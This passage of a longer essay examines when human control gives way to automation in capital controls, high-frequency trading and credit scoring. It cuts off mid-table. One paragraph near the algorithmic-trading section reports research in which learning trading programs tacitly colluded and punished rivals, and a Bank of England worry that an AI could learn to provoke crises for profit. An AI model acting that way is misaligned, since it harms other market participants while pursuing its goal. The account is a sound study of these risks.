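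Eric Helleiner's *States and the reemergence of global finance* (1994) puts more of the responsibility on governments, attributing the opening of capital markets largely to their political choices rather than to technology or economic pressure. Britain and the United States, for example, let banks in London build up a lightly regulated market in dollar deposits from the late 1950s. Helleiner also counts "non-decisions", when governments could have acted together to restrict capital flows but didn't. *The global capital market reconsidered* (Obstfeld, 2021) describes a good example. In 1973 Japan and several European countries proposed a cooperative system of controls that might have saved fixed exchange rates. The United States refused and announced that it would abolish its own controls the following year.

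Strange and Helleiner can both be largely right, because they have different principals in mind. In 1973 the rich countries together could probably have kept capital under control, but France or Japan alone could have done much less, since business would have moved to London or New York. Refusing to liberalise also became harder with time. Obstfeld describes a snowball effect, in which financial firms that profit from one round of liberalisation use the money to lobby for the next. By the late 1980s a joint refusal was still possible in principle, but it would have needed far more political will than in 1973.

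The sociologist Greta Krippner raises a different doubt in *Capitalizing on Crisis* (2011), arguing that American officials found it convenient to let markets make unpopular choices. In October 1979, for instance, the Federal Reserve announced that it would target the growth of the money supply and let interest rates move more freely. Rates rose to nearly 20%, and officials could blame the market for the pain. But the Fed had chosen this method itself, and it dropped the approach three years later. A politician's claim that markets have taken over a decision is therefore poor evidence that anyone has lost control. What happens when a government tries to take the decision back is better evidence.

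### Malaysia and Iceland

Malaysia imposed controls on its currency, the ringgit, on 1 September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. Speculators, mostly in Singapore, were paying interest of 20 to 40% to borrow ringgit and bet on its fall. Thailand, South Korea and Indonesia had already gone to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for loans. Malaysia instead effectively banned trading in ringgit outside the country, ordered that all ringgit held abroad be brought back, and barred foreigners from withdrawing their investments for a year. It exempted trade and long-term direct investment. It then fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar and cut interest rates.

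Malaysia's capital controls worked in the narrow sense that the fixed exchange rate held without a black market in foreign currency, as Kaplan and Rodrik (2002) report in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*. Whether the economy benefited depends on the comparison. In the year after September 1998, Malaysia's industrial growth, relative to its earlier trend, was 16.7 percentage points lower than South Korea's. But South Korea had gone to the IMF nine months before and was already recovering. When Kaplan and Rodrik compared each country's first year after its own emergency measures, Malaysia did 5.2 points better. They prefer the second comparison because pressure on the ringgit was still rising in August 1998. Critics think the panic was about to end across the region anyway.

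The clearest harms were political. The government's renewed control of the currency did not necessarily give Malaysians any control over their government. The prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed his deputy and rival, Anwar Ibrahim, within hours of fixing the ringgit, and the controls protected Mahathir from the capital flight that would probably have followed. Some observers also complained that he used the controls to rescue well-connected businesses.

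Capital controls did more harm in Iceland, mainly because it kept them so long. Its three main banks failed within ten days in the autumn of 2008, and the government restricted nearly all movements of capital to stop the króna from collapsing. It planned to lift the controls within two years, but they lasted more than eight, according to *IMF Advice on Crisis-Driven Capital Controls in Europe* (Honohan 2020). Foreigners held króna worth some 40% of national output and might all have sold at once. For years, the currency traded outside Iceland at a discount of typically more than 50%.

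Keeping the controls made them harder to remove. Icelandic pension funds could not buy foreign assets, so the amount they would want to move abroad kept growing (Central Banking, *The role of reserves in Iceland's post-crisis recovery*). The OECD (2013) found that households were putting too much of their savings into housing. In 2015, under threat of a tax, the failed banks' creditors gave up assets worth 17% of national output in return for access to the rest. The Government of Iceland announced the end of most controls in *Iceland Lifts Capital Controls* (2017), crediting them with preventing a wider crash but admitting that they had been an "onerous burden".

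### Overruling a market

Malaysia and Iceland show that states kept more of the right to overrule markets than Strange's argument suggests. Members of the European Union have given up some of that right by treaty, with exceptions. In 2013 Cyprus limited cash withdrawals to €300 a day and restricted payments abroad, even though it used the euro.

Governments are less good at seeing what is happening. They can follow an exchange rate second by second, yet the Bank of England's dealers saw little danger a week before the defence of the pound failed. Parliament saw even less. *How John Major and Norman Lamont hid the cost* (Chapman, 2018) reports that ministers concealed how far the reserves had fallen. In July 1993 the government still declined to tell the House of Lords what the defence had cost (Hansard, 1993).

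The time a government has to respond depends on when it starts. In the seven years after its officials' warning, Britain could have stayed out of the ERM or asked for a lower exchange rate. On the day of the crisis, it had a few hours. The Bank normally announced interest rate changes at 9.45 am, but the first rise came more than an hour late because ministers were reluctant to hurt people with mortgages.

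The consequences of taking control back are the hardest to judge. Malaysia relaxed its ban on withdrawing investments after five months, and by May 1999 it could borrow abroad again, at 3.3 percentage points above the US government's rate. Iceland took most of a decade to lift its controls. Both are small economies whose currencies few foreigners need. No country with a financial centre like London or New York has reimposed broad controls since the 1980s, so nobody knows what the consequences would be there.

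## Too little time to step in: algorithmic trading

On Black Wednesday the British government had a few hours to defend the pound. In the steepest part of the American flash crash of 6 May 2010, the most heavily traded share-index contract lost 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Even someone who could see every price and had full authority to halt trading would have needed most of those seconds just to suspect a problem.

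An overseer has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and act. If that takes longer than the event, the right to overrule and good information are no use until it is over. Suppose a faulty program buys $1 million worth of shares a second, and its overseer needs 30 seconds to notice, a minute to decide and ten seconds to reach the switch. The firm ends up with $100 million worth of shares it didn't want. If the program runs ten times faster and the overseer takes the same time to respond, the firm ends up with $1 billion worth.

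An order is an instruction to buy or sell, often with a limit on the price. Each specialist on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled particular stocks and had a duty to keep trading in them orderly, if necessary by buying when few others would. A trading algorithm is a program that decides things such as an order's timing, price or size. In high-frequency trading, firms use very fast algorithms to trade with their own money, usually holding shares only briefly and owning almost none at the end of the day.

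### From ten seconds to less than one

The SEC's concept release of January 2010 measured how trading in NYSE-listed stocks had changed in under five years.

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Average time the NYSE took to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Trades a day, on all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
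| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The NYSE's own volume fell only from roughly 1.7 billion shares a day to 1.5 billion. Its share of trading fell much more sharply because total volume nearly tripled over the period, with most of the growth on other, highly automated venues. The number of trades matters more for oversight. In a trading day of six and a half hours, 22.1 million trades come to about 940 a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one.

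Several dates could mark the loss of human control over individual trades. Electronic venues took business from dealers in the 1990s, helped by SEC rules of 1996 on how dealers must display customers' orders. In April 2001 American exchanges began to quote prices in cents, which cut the margins that traditional dealers depended on. Older rules had stopped brokers from ignoring a better price on another exchange, even if a person on a trading floor had to respond to the order by hand. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, protected only prices that a computer could accept at once. The NYSE opened its displayed prices to fully automated access in October 2006.

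Regulation NMS comes closest to being a decision, since a public body chose it after a public debate. But the debate was about speed and fair prices, and nearly everyone who commented thought the protection for manual prices was badly outdated. For NYSE-listed stocks, the borderline zone runs from about January 2005, when a person could still step into a typical small trade, to October 2009, when a person no longer could. Stocks listed on Nasdaq, a rival exchange, had gone through the same change years earlier.

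Most of the firms that replaced the specialists had no duty to keep trading when prices fell. Less than four months before the crash, the SEC asked in its release whether their orders were "phantom liquidity" that would disappear when investors most needed it. It also raised the possibility that many fast traders with similar strategies could lose money at the same time and cause large price swings.

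### What people said in October 2009

Senators had discussed the danger even earlier, at a hearing on 28 October 2009 recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Dark Pools, Flash Orders, High-Frequency Trading, and Other Market Structure Issues* (2010). Senator Ted Kaufman said that high-frequency trading had grown from 30% to 70% of daily volume in a few years, and that in markets that develop too fast "a breakdown can trigger disaster". Robert Gasser, who ran a brokerage firm, worried that a trader's typing error could move whole markets.

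The traders at the hearing agreed most about "naked access", in which a broker let a customer send orders to an exchange under the broker's name that skipped the broker's own checks. Daniel Mathisson of Credit Suisse, a bank that handled about one in seven shares traded in the United States that year, said it raised issues of systemic risk. The SEC's representative, James Brigagliano, called it a front-burner issue.

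Other witnesses were less worried. William O'Brien, the head of a large electronic venue, called the market's structure "fundamentally fair and sound" and pointed out that it had kept working through the 2008 financial crisis. Peter Driscoll, a trader for institutional investors, said he could see when others were trying to exploit his orders and could then withdraw those orders. He also thought new rules for cancelling mistaken trades had removed much of the risk from typing errors. Senator Bob Corker wanted to take high-frequency trading "off the table" as a problem because he had heard no complaints about it.

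The regulators lacked basic facts. Brigagliano said that high-frequency trading had no clear definition, and that the SEC was still trying to learn more about who these traders were and what they did. The SEC had no single record of orders across all venues. Even the number of dark pools, private venues that don't display their prices, was disputed. Senator Jim Bunning counted 29, while a broker at the hearing had found 42. Kaufman complained that the first time category on an SEC form for judging trades was "0-9 seconds". His complaint was slightly unfair, because the category covered only orders that brokers couldn't fill at once. But those included many of the orders that fast traders placed and cancelled within a second.

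Several people foresaw a breakdown and named some of the right causes, but none could have said how close it was, because nobody had the data.

### Thirty-six minutes in May

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. The main indices were down more than 4% when they dropped a further 5 to 6% within minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The report traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only electronically.

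1. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time it took.
2. High-frequency traders and other middlemen bought many of the contracts at first. They didn't want to keep them, so they soon sold them on, largely to one another.
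3. This raised the volume, and the program sold faster in response. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts.
4. By 2.45 and 28 seconds, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
5. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and soon began to recover.
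6. Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3 pm, people and programs made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2.40. Some shares changed hands for a cent.
7. By 3.08 pm most prices were roughly back where they had been before the plunge.

The program's own sales could add to the trading volume and so cause it to sell faster. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next minute. If each of those changes hands five times, the volume rises to 29,000 and the program then sells 2,610. If nothing else changes, its sales level off at about 3,270 a minute, 82% more than at the start. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), its sales keep accelerating until it has no contracts left or there are no more buyers.

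The same company had once sold as many contracts in a day using a mixture of manual orders and algorithms that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The company was not obliged to use the program, and by choosing it gave up much of its own time to react. It could also have switched the program off at any point in the 13 minutes before the pause.

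The official account is disputed. The program accounted for less than 9% of the contracts traded while it ran, so others did most of the selling. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 trading accounts. They looked for middlemen, meaning accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any moment, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders.

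These 16 accounts did about a third of all trading on the three ordinary days. On 6 May and before, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the way they traded as prices fell, though they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as prices dropped further. But even on calm days they were quick to trade in the direction the price was about to move. In the last 100 contracts traded before a price rise, for example, they made 58% of the purchases that took up a waiting offer, compared with 34% normally.

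If this is right, the market had come to depend on middlemen who could hold only small positions, and the fast traders neither started the crash nor withdrew during it. The study is a limited check on the official report, because an early version of it was one of the report's sources and because it covers the E-mini but not the individual shares, where the strangest prices occurred.

Those prices also make it less clear that more human intervention would have helped. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp move so that staff could assess the situation before trading resumed. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. The NYSE slowed trading in many stocks under its own price limits, while other venues, which by then handled most of the volume, kept trading.

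The regulators took almost five months to reconstruct those 36 minutes. They released *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) on 18 May, but according to the minutes of a CFTC and SEC meeting six days later, they still faced an "enormity of data" from many sources. The final report came out on 30 September, but the authorities did not publicly connect Navinder Sarao with the crash until 2015. That year, American prosecutors charged Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, with using a program to place huge sell orders in the E-mini that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. It is unclear how much he contributed to the crash, because he had turned the program off a few minutes before the steepest fall.

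### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million because a technician forgot to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders meant for the new software activated the old function, which no longer counted how many shares it had already bought or sold.

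Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left it owning $3.5 billion of shares and short another $3.15 billion. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected them. At that average pace, the account passed the limit in less than a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

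A person who reacted within ten seconds would still have let through about $25 million in unwanted positions, but Knight would probably have lost only a small fraction of that in closing them. So speed alone doesn't explain the disaster. Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen gave no alarm, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. From about 8 am, 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they weren't designed as warnings and nobody acted on them. After the trouble began, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

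Knight could have disconnected its own system at any time, so it passed the first of the four tests. It still needed rescue money within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

### Regaining control at a slower level

After the flash crash, regulators relied on rules that automatically stop trading to give people time to think, rather than trying to bring people back into individual trades.

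| Safeguard | What triggers it | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's safeguard for the E-mini, as of 2010 | Automatic sell or buy orders would move the price by more than 6 index points | 5 seconds |
| Limits for single stocks, since 2013 | The price is stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, for most large stocks 5% either side of its recent average | 5 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2, since 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes, except near the end of the day |
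| Market-wide halt, level 3, since 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 20% | The rest of the day |

Market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, were introduced after the crash of October 1987. They didn't operate in the flash crash because they required the Dow Jones average to fall by at least 10%, and the threshold rose to 20% after 2.30 pm. Regulators lowered the thresholds afterwards.

The new thresholds first halted trading in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The halts worked as designed, but it is hard to tell how much they helped, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. Prices were falling because of real news, which a pause can't change, and the index still closed down 9.5% on 12 March and 12% on 16 March.

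Halts can also do harm. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, presents a model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold for a halt, because investors want to sell before trading stops. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't price a fund while those shares were not trading.

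The SEC also acted on the danger that the traders had agreed about in 2009. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, ended naked access by requiring brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and to keep those checks under their "direct and exclusive control". The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks meet the rule. Knight collapsed after the rule had taken effect, and the $12 million fine it received from the SEC in October 2013 was the first penalty under the rule. Knight had mostly listed its existing checks and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the software behind them failed.

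Checks that a person can override offer less protection than they seem to. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of the order and displayed 711 warnings. The trader, who could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, overrode the warnings. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later.

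Regulators' ability to see what happened has improved more slowly. In 2012, the SEC ordered a consolidated audit trail, a single record of every order in American shares and options. Firms began reporting to it in June 2020, ten years after the flash crash. They have until the following morning to report, so the record helps investigators but can't help anyone intervene in time.

### "Limited or no human intervention"

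The European Union's MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, draws a legal line between human and automated trading. Trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". A firm that trades this way must test its algorithms, tell its regulator about them and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

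"Limited" is vague, and on its own it would invite the argument from the heap of wheat, since a firm could always say that its traders' intervention was slightly more than limited. The European Commission removed most of this vagueness in a later regulation, under which human intervention counts as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of creating or executing an order. A trader who chooses the share, the amount and the day, and leaves only the exact second to a program, is therefore engaged in algorithmic trading.

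The law exempts systems that only pass orders on to a trading venue. Knight called its faulty system a router, but the system also split up customers' orders and decided how many shares to send, so it would probably have counted as algorithmic.

For high-frequency trading, the EU added a numerical threshold. A firm can qualify by sending an average of at least two messages a second about a single share or other instrument on one venue, or four a second about all instruments there. Nothing important changes between 1.9 messages a second and 2, but a regulator can apply the threshold by counting messages. In 2009, the US had no agreed definition of high-frequency trading.

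The two lines determine who has to take precautions. They don't mark the point at which people lose control, since a firm that crosses both may supervise its programs better than a firm with a single slow algorithm. The first line covers almost everyone, which is an advantage when requiring precautions but would make it useless for telling the few dangerous systems from the many ordinary ones.

### Programs that learn

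The algorithm behind the flash crash followed a rule that fits into one sentence, but recent research is about programs that work out their own rules. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let learning programs trade in a simulated market. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, which raised their profits at the expense of others. In some markets they learned to punish a rival that traded more aggressively. In noisier markets they reached the same result through flawed learning, because each stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky results and never tried it again.

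These were simple programs in an artificial market, so the result doesn't show that real traders' systems collude. It does reveal a gap in safeguards such as price limits and order checks, which catch extreme trades. Every trade in this experiment would look normal, so an overseer would have no obvious reason to step in, even with plenty of time to do so.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and found that they stuck to the trading strategies he gave them, even unprofitable ones. He warned that if many investors used similar models, the models might react to news in the same way and move prices together. The Bank of England raised the same concern in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). The Bank also said it needed to watch for the possibility that an AI system could learn that it makes more money in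 a crisis and act to make one more likely. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the Treasury and the financial regulator for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

### Control of a trade and control of the market

The investor who sends an order does poorly on the four tests while the order is under way. He is allowed to cancel it, but a computer has usually filled it before he can, and he sees the result only when it is too late to change. He can easily take back control, however, by setting a price limit or by splitting the order up and sending the parts by hand, as the mutual fund company had partly done on the earlier occasion. This is much harder for a high-frequency firm, because taking back control would leave it with no business.

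An exchange would also find it hard to go back to manual trading. When the NYSE closed its floor for two months from 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic, its computers handled all the trading, but the floor could not have managed for a day without them. If one exchange did switch back, its customers would leave for others, as many had already done by 2009.

Regulators are in a stronger position because they can halt trading, rewrite the rules or ban a practice on all exchanges at once. They can act in time only through decisions made in advance, such as the 7% threshold, but they make those decisions themselves and changed them after 2010, when the existing ones proved inadequate. Their weakness is that they get information late. They took months to learn what had happened on 6 May and years to learn about Sarao's part in it.

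Regulators could also slow trading down. In its 2010 release, the SEC asked whether exchanges should collect orders and process them together once a second, or traders should have to leave an order open for at least a second before cancelling it. It has imposed neither rule. Either rule would have made it less profitable to be a thousandth of a second faster than a competitor, but a second is still too short for a person to judge a trade.

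## When a score becomes the decision: automated credit scoring

Trades that finish in less than a second are too fast for anyone to intervene, but a loan officer has time to consider an application. The file usually includes a credit score, which estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and the officer may be free to ignore it. If she never does, the score determines who gets a loan, and her authority is only formal even though she has time to use it. The same is true of any recommendation that someone is free to reject but never does.

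### Points, cut-offs and overrides

A scorecard assigns points for facts about an applicant, and the total is the score. The first commercial scorecards were printed cards. The sociologist Martha Poon recounts in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007) that their makers chose a formula that needed only addition, because clerks in small American towns had to work out the scores by hand. An invented scorecard with four questions shows the method.

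| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Years at current address | Under two: 10. Two or more: 25 |
| Missed payments in the past year | None: 60. One: 30. More: 0 |
| Length of credit history | Under three years: 15. Longer: 40 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under half: 50. Half or more: 20 |

Suppose the lender approves applicants with at least 120 points, refuses those with fewer than 100 and sends the rest to a loan officer. One woman moved house six months ago, has missed no payments, has a long credit history and uses most of her limit. She gets 10 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 130 points, so the lender approves her. A man who has lived at one address for years but missed a payment gets 25 + 30 + 40 + 20 = 115. An officer reads his file, finds that he was in hospital when he missed the payment, and approves him.

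The points come from records of past borrowers. Statisticians often scale them so that a fixed number of extra points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose 20 points double the odds, and that among past borrowers with 120 points, 15 repaid for every one who defaulted. The odds are then 30 to 1 at 140 points and 7.5 to 1 at 100. If the lender earns $100 on a good loan and loses $1,500 on a bad one, it breaks even at 15 to 1, so 120 is a sensible cut-off. If a bad loan cost it $3,000, it would need a cut-off of 140. So the statistics alone can't determine who gets credit. Each bank chooses a cut-off to suit the level of risk it is willing to take, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), which the FDIC, a US bank regulator, wrote for its examiners.

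An override is a decision that goes against the score's recommendation. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 600 score at least 120, 150 fall in the middle band and 250 score below 100. If officers refuse 12 of the 600 and approve 20 of the 250, they have made 32 overrides in 850 cases, a rate of 3.8%. The 150 in the middle band don't count, because their scores came with no recommendation. The rate is 2% among high scorers and 8% among low scorers.

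The middle band can be large. In an article for the Boston Fed, the economist Stanley Longhofer called "override" the wrong word for mortgages, because mortgage scoring sorts applications into yes, no and maybe, and a person judges the many maybes. He wrote that for credit cards the score is often the only thing a lender considers, and departures from the cut-off are relatively rare.

American regulators discouraged overrides. A federal bank regulator, the OCC (1997), warned that too many could undermine a scoring model. BankersOnline, a trade site, told lenders that examiners were informally using a limit of 10%, and that a bank above it wasn't really following its scoring system. One concern was fairness, since an officer who makes many exceptions may make them for people she likes. But officers who have to justify every exception will probably make fewer, so this pressure also helps turn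 the score into the decision.

### From judging cases to pressing a button

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes three stages in the automation of large public agencies. One of its examples is the Dutch office that awarded student grants.

| Stage | What the staff do | Dutch student grants |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Judge each case | Before computers arrived in the mid-1960s |
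| Screen-level | Enter data into a program and accept its result | In practice by the early 1980s, in law from 1986 |
| System-level | Design and maintain the software, and look at a case only if someone complains | Gradually, from about 1996 |

Officials at the first stage had a lot of freedom. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A girl could get a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The first computers only stored information and printed letters, but automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant but did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. The 1986 law, which described the assessment in great detail, confirmed a change that had already happened.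 The borderline zone therefore runs from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s.

The same country automated speeding fines much more abruptly. Until 1990, police officers, prosecutors and judges could consider why someone had been speeding. A new law then introduced fixed fines, which a central agency's computers sent out without human involvement. Because the legislature chose to remove human judgement, the change has an exact date.

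Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the systems. A designer has to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions, and so makes policy much as the old officials did. The designers of the student finance system, for example, built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every student, not just those one official deals with, though a court can also correct it for all of them at once.

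Scorecard designers have similar discretion. According to Poon, they had to decide what counted as a bad borrower, which could be someone who had missed one payment or someone who had paid nothing for three months. A loan officer who never overrides the score accepts that choice, probably without knowing what it was.

### How American lenders came to rely on scores

In the late 1950s Fair, Isaac & Company, a small Californian firm, wrote to fifty large American lenders to explain credit scoring. Poon reports that only one replied, a finance company in St. Louis, which had its first scorecards in 1958 and a system for all 800 of its offices by 1960. Fair, Isaac built each scorecard from one lender's own records. Its staff photographed paper files in loan offices, and women working at home coded them for punch cards.

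Many people who made credit decisions for a living disliked automated scoring. *The End of Judgment* (Lauer, 2016) describes managers who resisted turning creditworthiness into a black box. Noel Capon objected in *Credit Scoring Systems: A Critical Analysis* (1982) that designers would use any characteristic that separated good borrowers from bad ones, without having to explain why it should matter.

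The law gave lenders a reason to prefer formulas. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. The rules under the act distinguish a lender's judgement from a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Developers must base such a system on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and the lender must keep checking that it predicts repayment. The system may then consider age, as long as it doesn't count old age against anyone. A lender accused of discrimination could defend a tested formula more easily than a loan officer's impression.

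In the 1980s lenders began to score people who hadn't applied for credit. Credit bureaus, companies that collect records of people's debts and payments, ran scorecards on their files, and lenders mailed credit card offers to those who scored well. No loan officer judged these people individually. Fair, Isaac, the company now known as FICO, introduced its first general-purpose score in 1989, according to Credit.com's *Who Is Fair Isaac?*, and by 1991 all three national bureaus supplied one. Payment history makes up 35% of a FICO score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and types of credit 10% each, according to Rice and Swesnik (2014).

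Mortgages followed in 1995, when Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, built FICO scores into its new automated system for assessing those loans. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, argues that this unintentionally helped to create the subprime mortgage market that collapsed from 2006. Freddie Mac wanted a consistent standard for safe loans, but the scores also ranked everyone who fell short of it, so other lenders could charge those people more instead of refusing them.

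The years 1958, 1974, 1989 and 1995 are all candidate dates for when the score became the decision, but lenders gave up human judgement at different times for different products. A single lender could have dated its own change quite well by recording each year how often its staff overrode the score. Neither Congress nor the Bank of England had such a simple measure.

### Whether officers judged better

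Supporters of scoring replied that loan officers were inconsistent and often prejudiced. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Munnell, Tootell and colleagues found that Boston lenders in 1990 were about 8 percentage points more likely to refuse black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Other economists disputed the data, but discrimination by American lenders was already well known. A scorecard applies the same point system to every applicant and contains no question about race.

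Credit scoring can still disadvantage some groups. Collins, Harvey and Nigro, in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, examined 2,266 applications for home improvement loans that one bank received in 1996. They compared the bank's actual decisions with those it would have made by strictly following a score, setting the cut-off to give the same overall refusal rate of 41.7%.

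| How the bank decides | Gap in refusal rates between applicants with below-median incomes and the rest |
|---|---|
| As it actually did, with scores and human review | 23.5 percentage points |
| By its own ten-factor scorecard alone | 30.8 percentage points |
| By a credit bureau's score alone | 11.4 percentage points |

The bank staff's actual decisions were more favorable to poorer applicants than the bank's scorecard would have been, but the bureau's score would have been more favorable still. The choice between the two scorecards therefore made more difference than the choice between the bank's scorecard and its staff, which supports Bovens and Zouridis's point about designers. Collins and colleagues had no data on who repaid, so they couldn't tell which method judged applicants most accurately.

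The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) did have such data. Its staff followed the credit records of 301,536 people from June 2003 to December 2004. In every major demographic group, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind on their payments. Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than white and Asian people, but the information in the scores was not a substitute for race. Black borrowers fell behind more often than others with the same scores, while recent immigrants fell behind less often than their scores predicted. This is evidence against the claim that scores understated how reliably black borrowers repaid. However, the staff lacked good data on wealth, education and employment, which might explain some of the differences.

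It therefore seems to have been reasonable to delegate credit decisions to scoring. The loan officers it replaced sometimes judged much worse. But a score that is accurate overall can still be wrong about the man who was in hospital, and he needs someone who is allowed and willing to override it.

### A court names the point

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores consumers. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

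The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA could argue that its score was not a decision, and a bank could argue that its decision was not solely automated because an employee had approved it. If both were right, neither would have made a solely automated decision, even when the score had determined the outcome.

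The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, closed this gap in three steps.

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA calculates its scores automatically.
3. A score significantly affects someone if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases".

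Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The ruling did not ban scoring. A company may make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The Court left the German judges to check whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

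The Court thus put the end of human decision at the moment SCHUFA's computer produces the score, before anyone at the bank opens the file. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counts as a decision only because of a factual finding about lenders and how they use it. The same score could be a decision for one bank and only advice for another, depending on whether the bank always follows it. This describes real authority correctly, but it is an awkward rule for SCHUFA because its legal duties then vary with its customers' habits.

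### Lenders who follow the score 70%, 95% or 99.9% of the time

The Court didn't say what percentage of low scorers a lender must refuse for the ruling to apply. A lender that refuses 99.9% of them clearly falls under the ruling, and one that refuses 70% probably doesn't. One that refuses 95% probably falls under it too, but could reasonably argue otherwise.

The percentage also depends on which applicants are counted. The Court considered only people with low scores. Suppose officers in the earlier example approve all 600 high scorers and 75 of the 250 low scorers. They follow the score in 91% of the 850 cases but refuse only 70% of low scorers, so the lender and its critics could quote very different figures for the same conduct.

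A high percentage can also mean two things, as with Congress's rare reversals of agency decisions. The officer may have given up judging, or she may judge every case and usually agree with the score. Let *f* be the share of cases in which she follows the score, and *a* the share in which she would have reached the same result without it. If she never departs from the score when she agrees with it, the share of disagreements in which she gives way is

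(*f* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

| She follows the score in | Gives way if she would agree in 60% of cases | Gives way if she would agree in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
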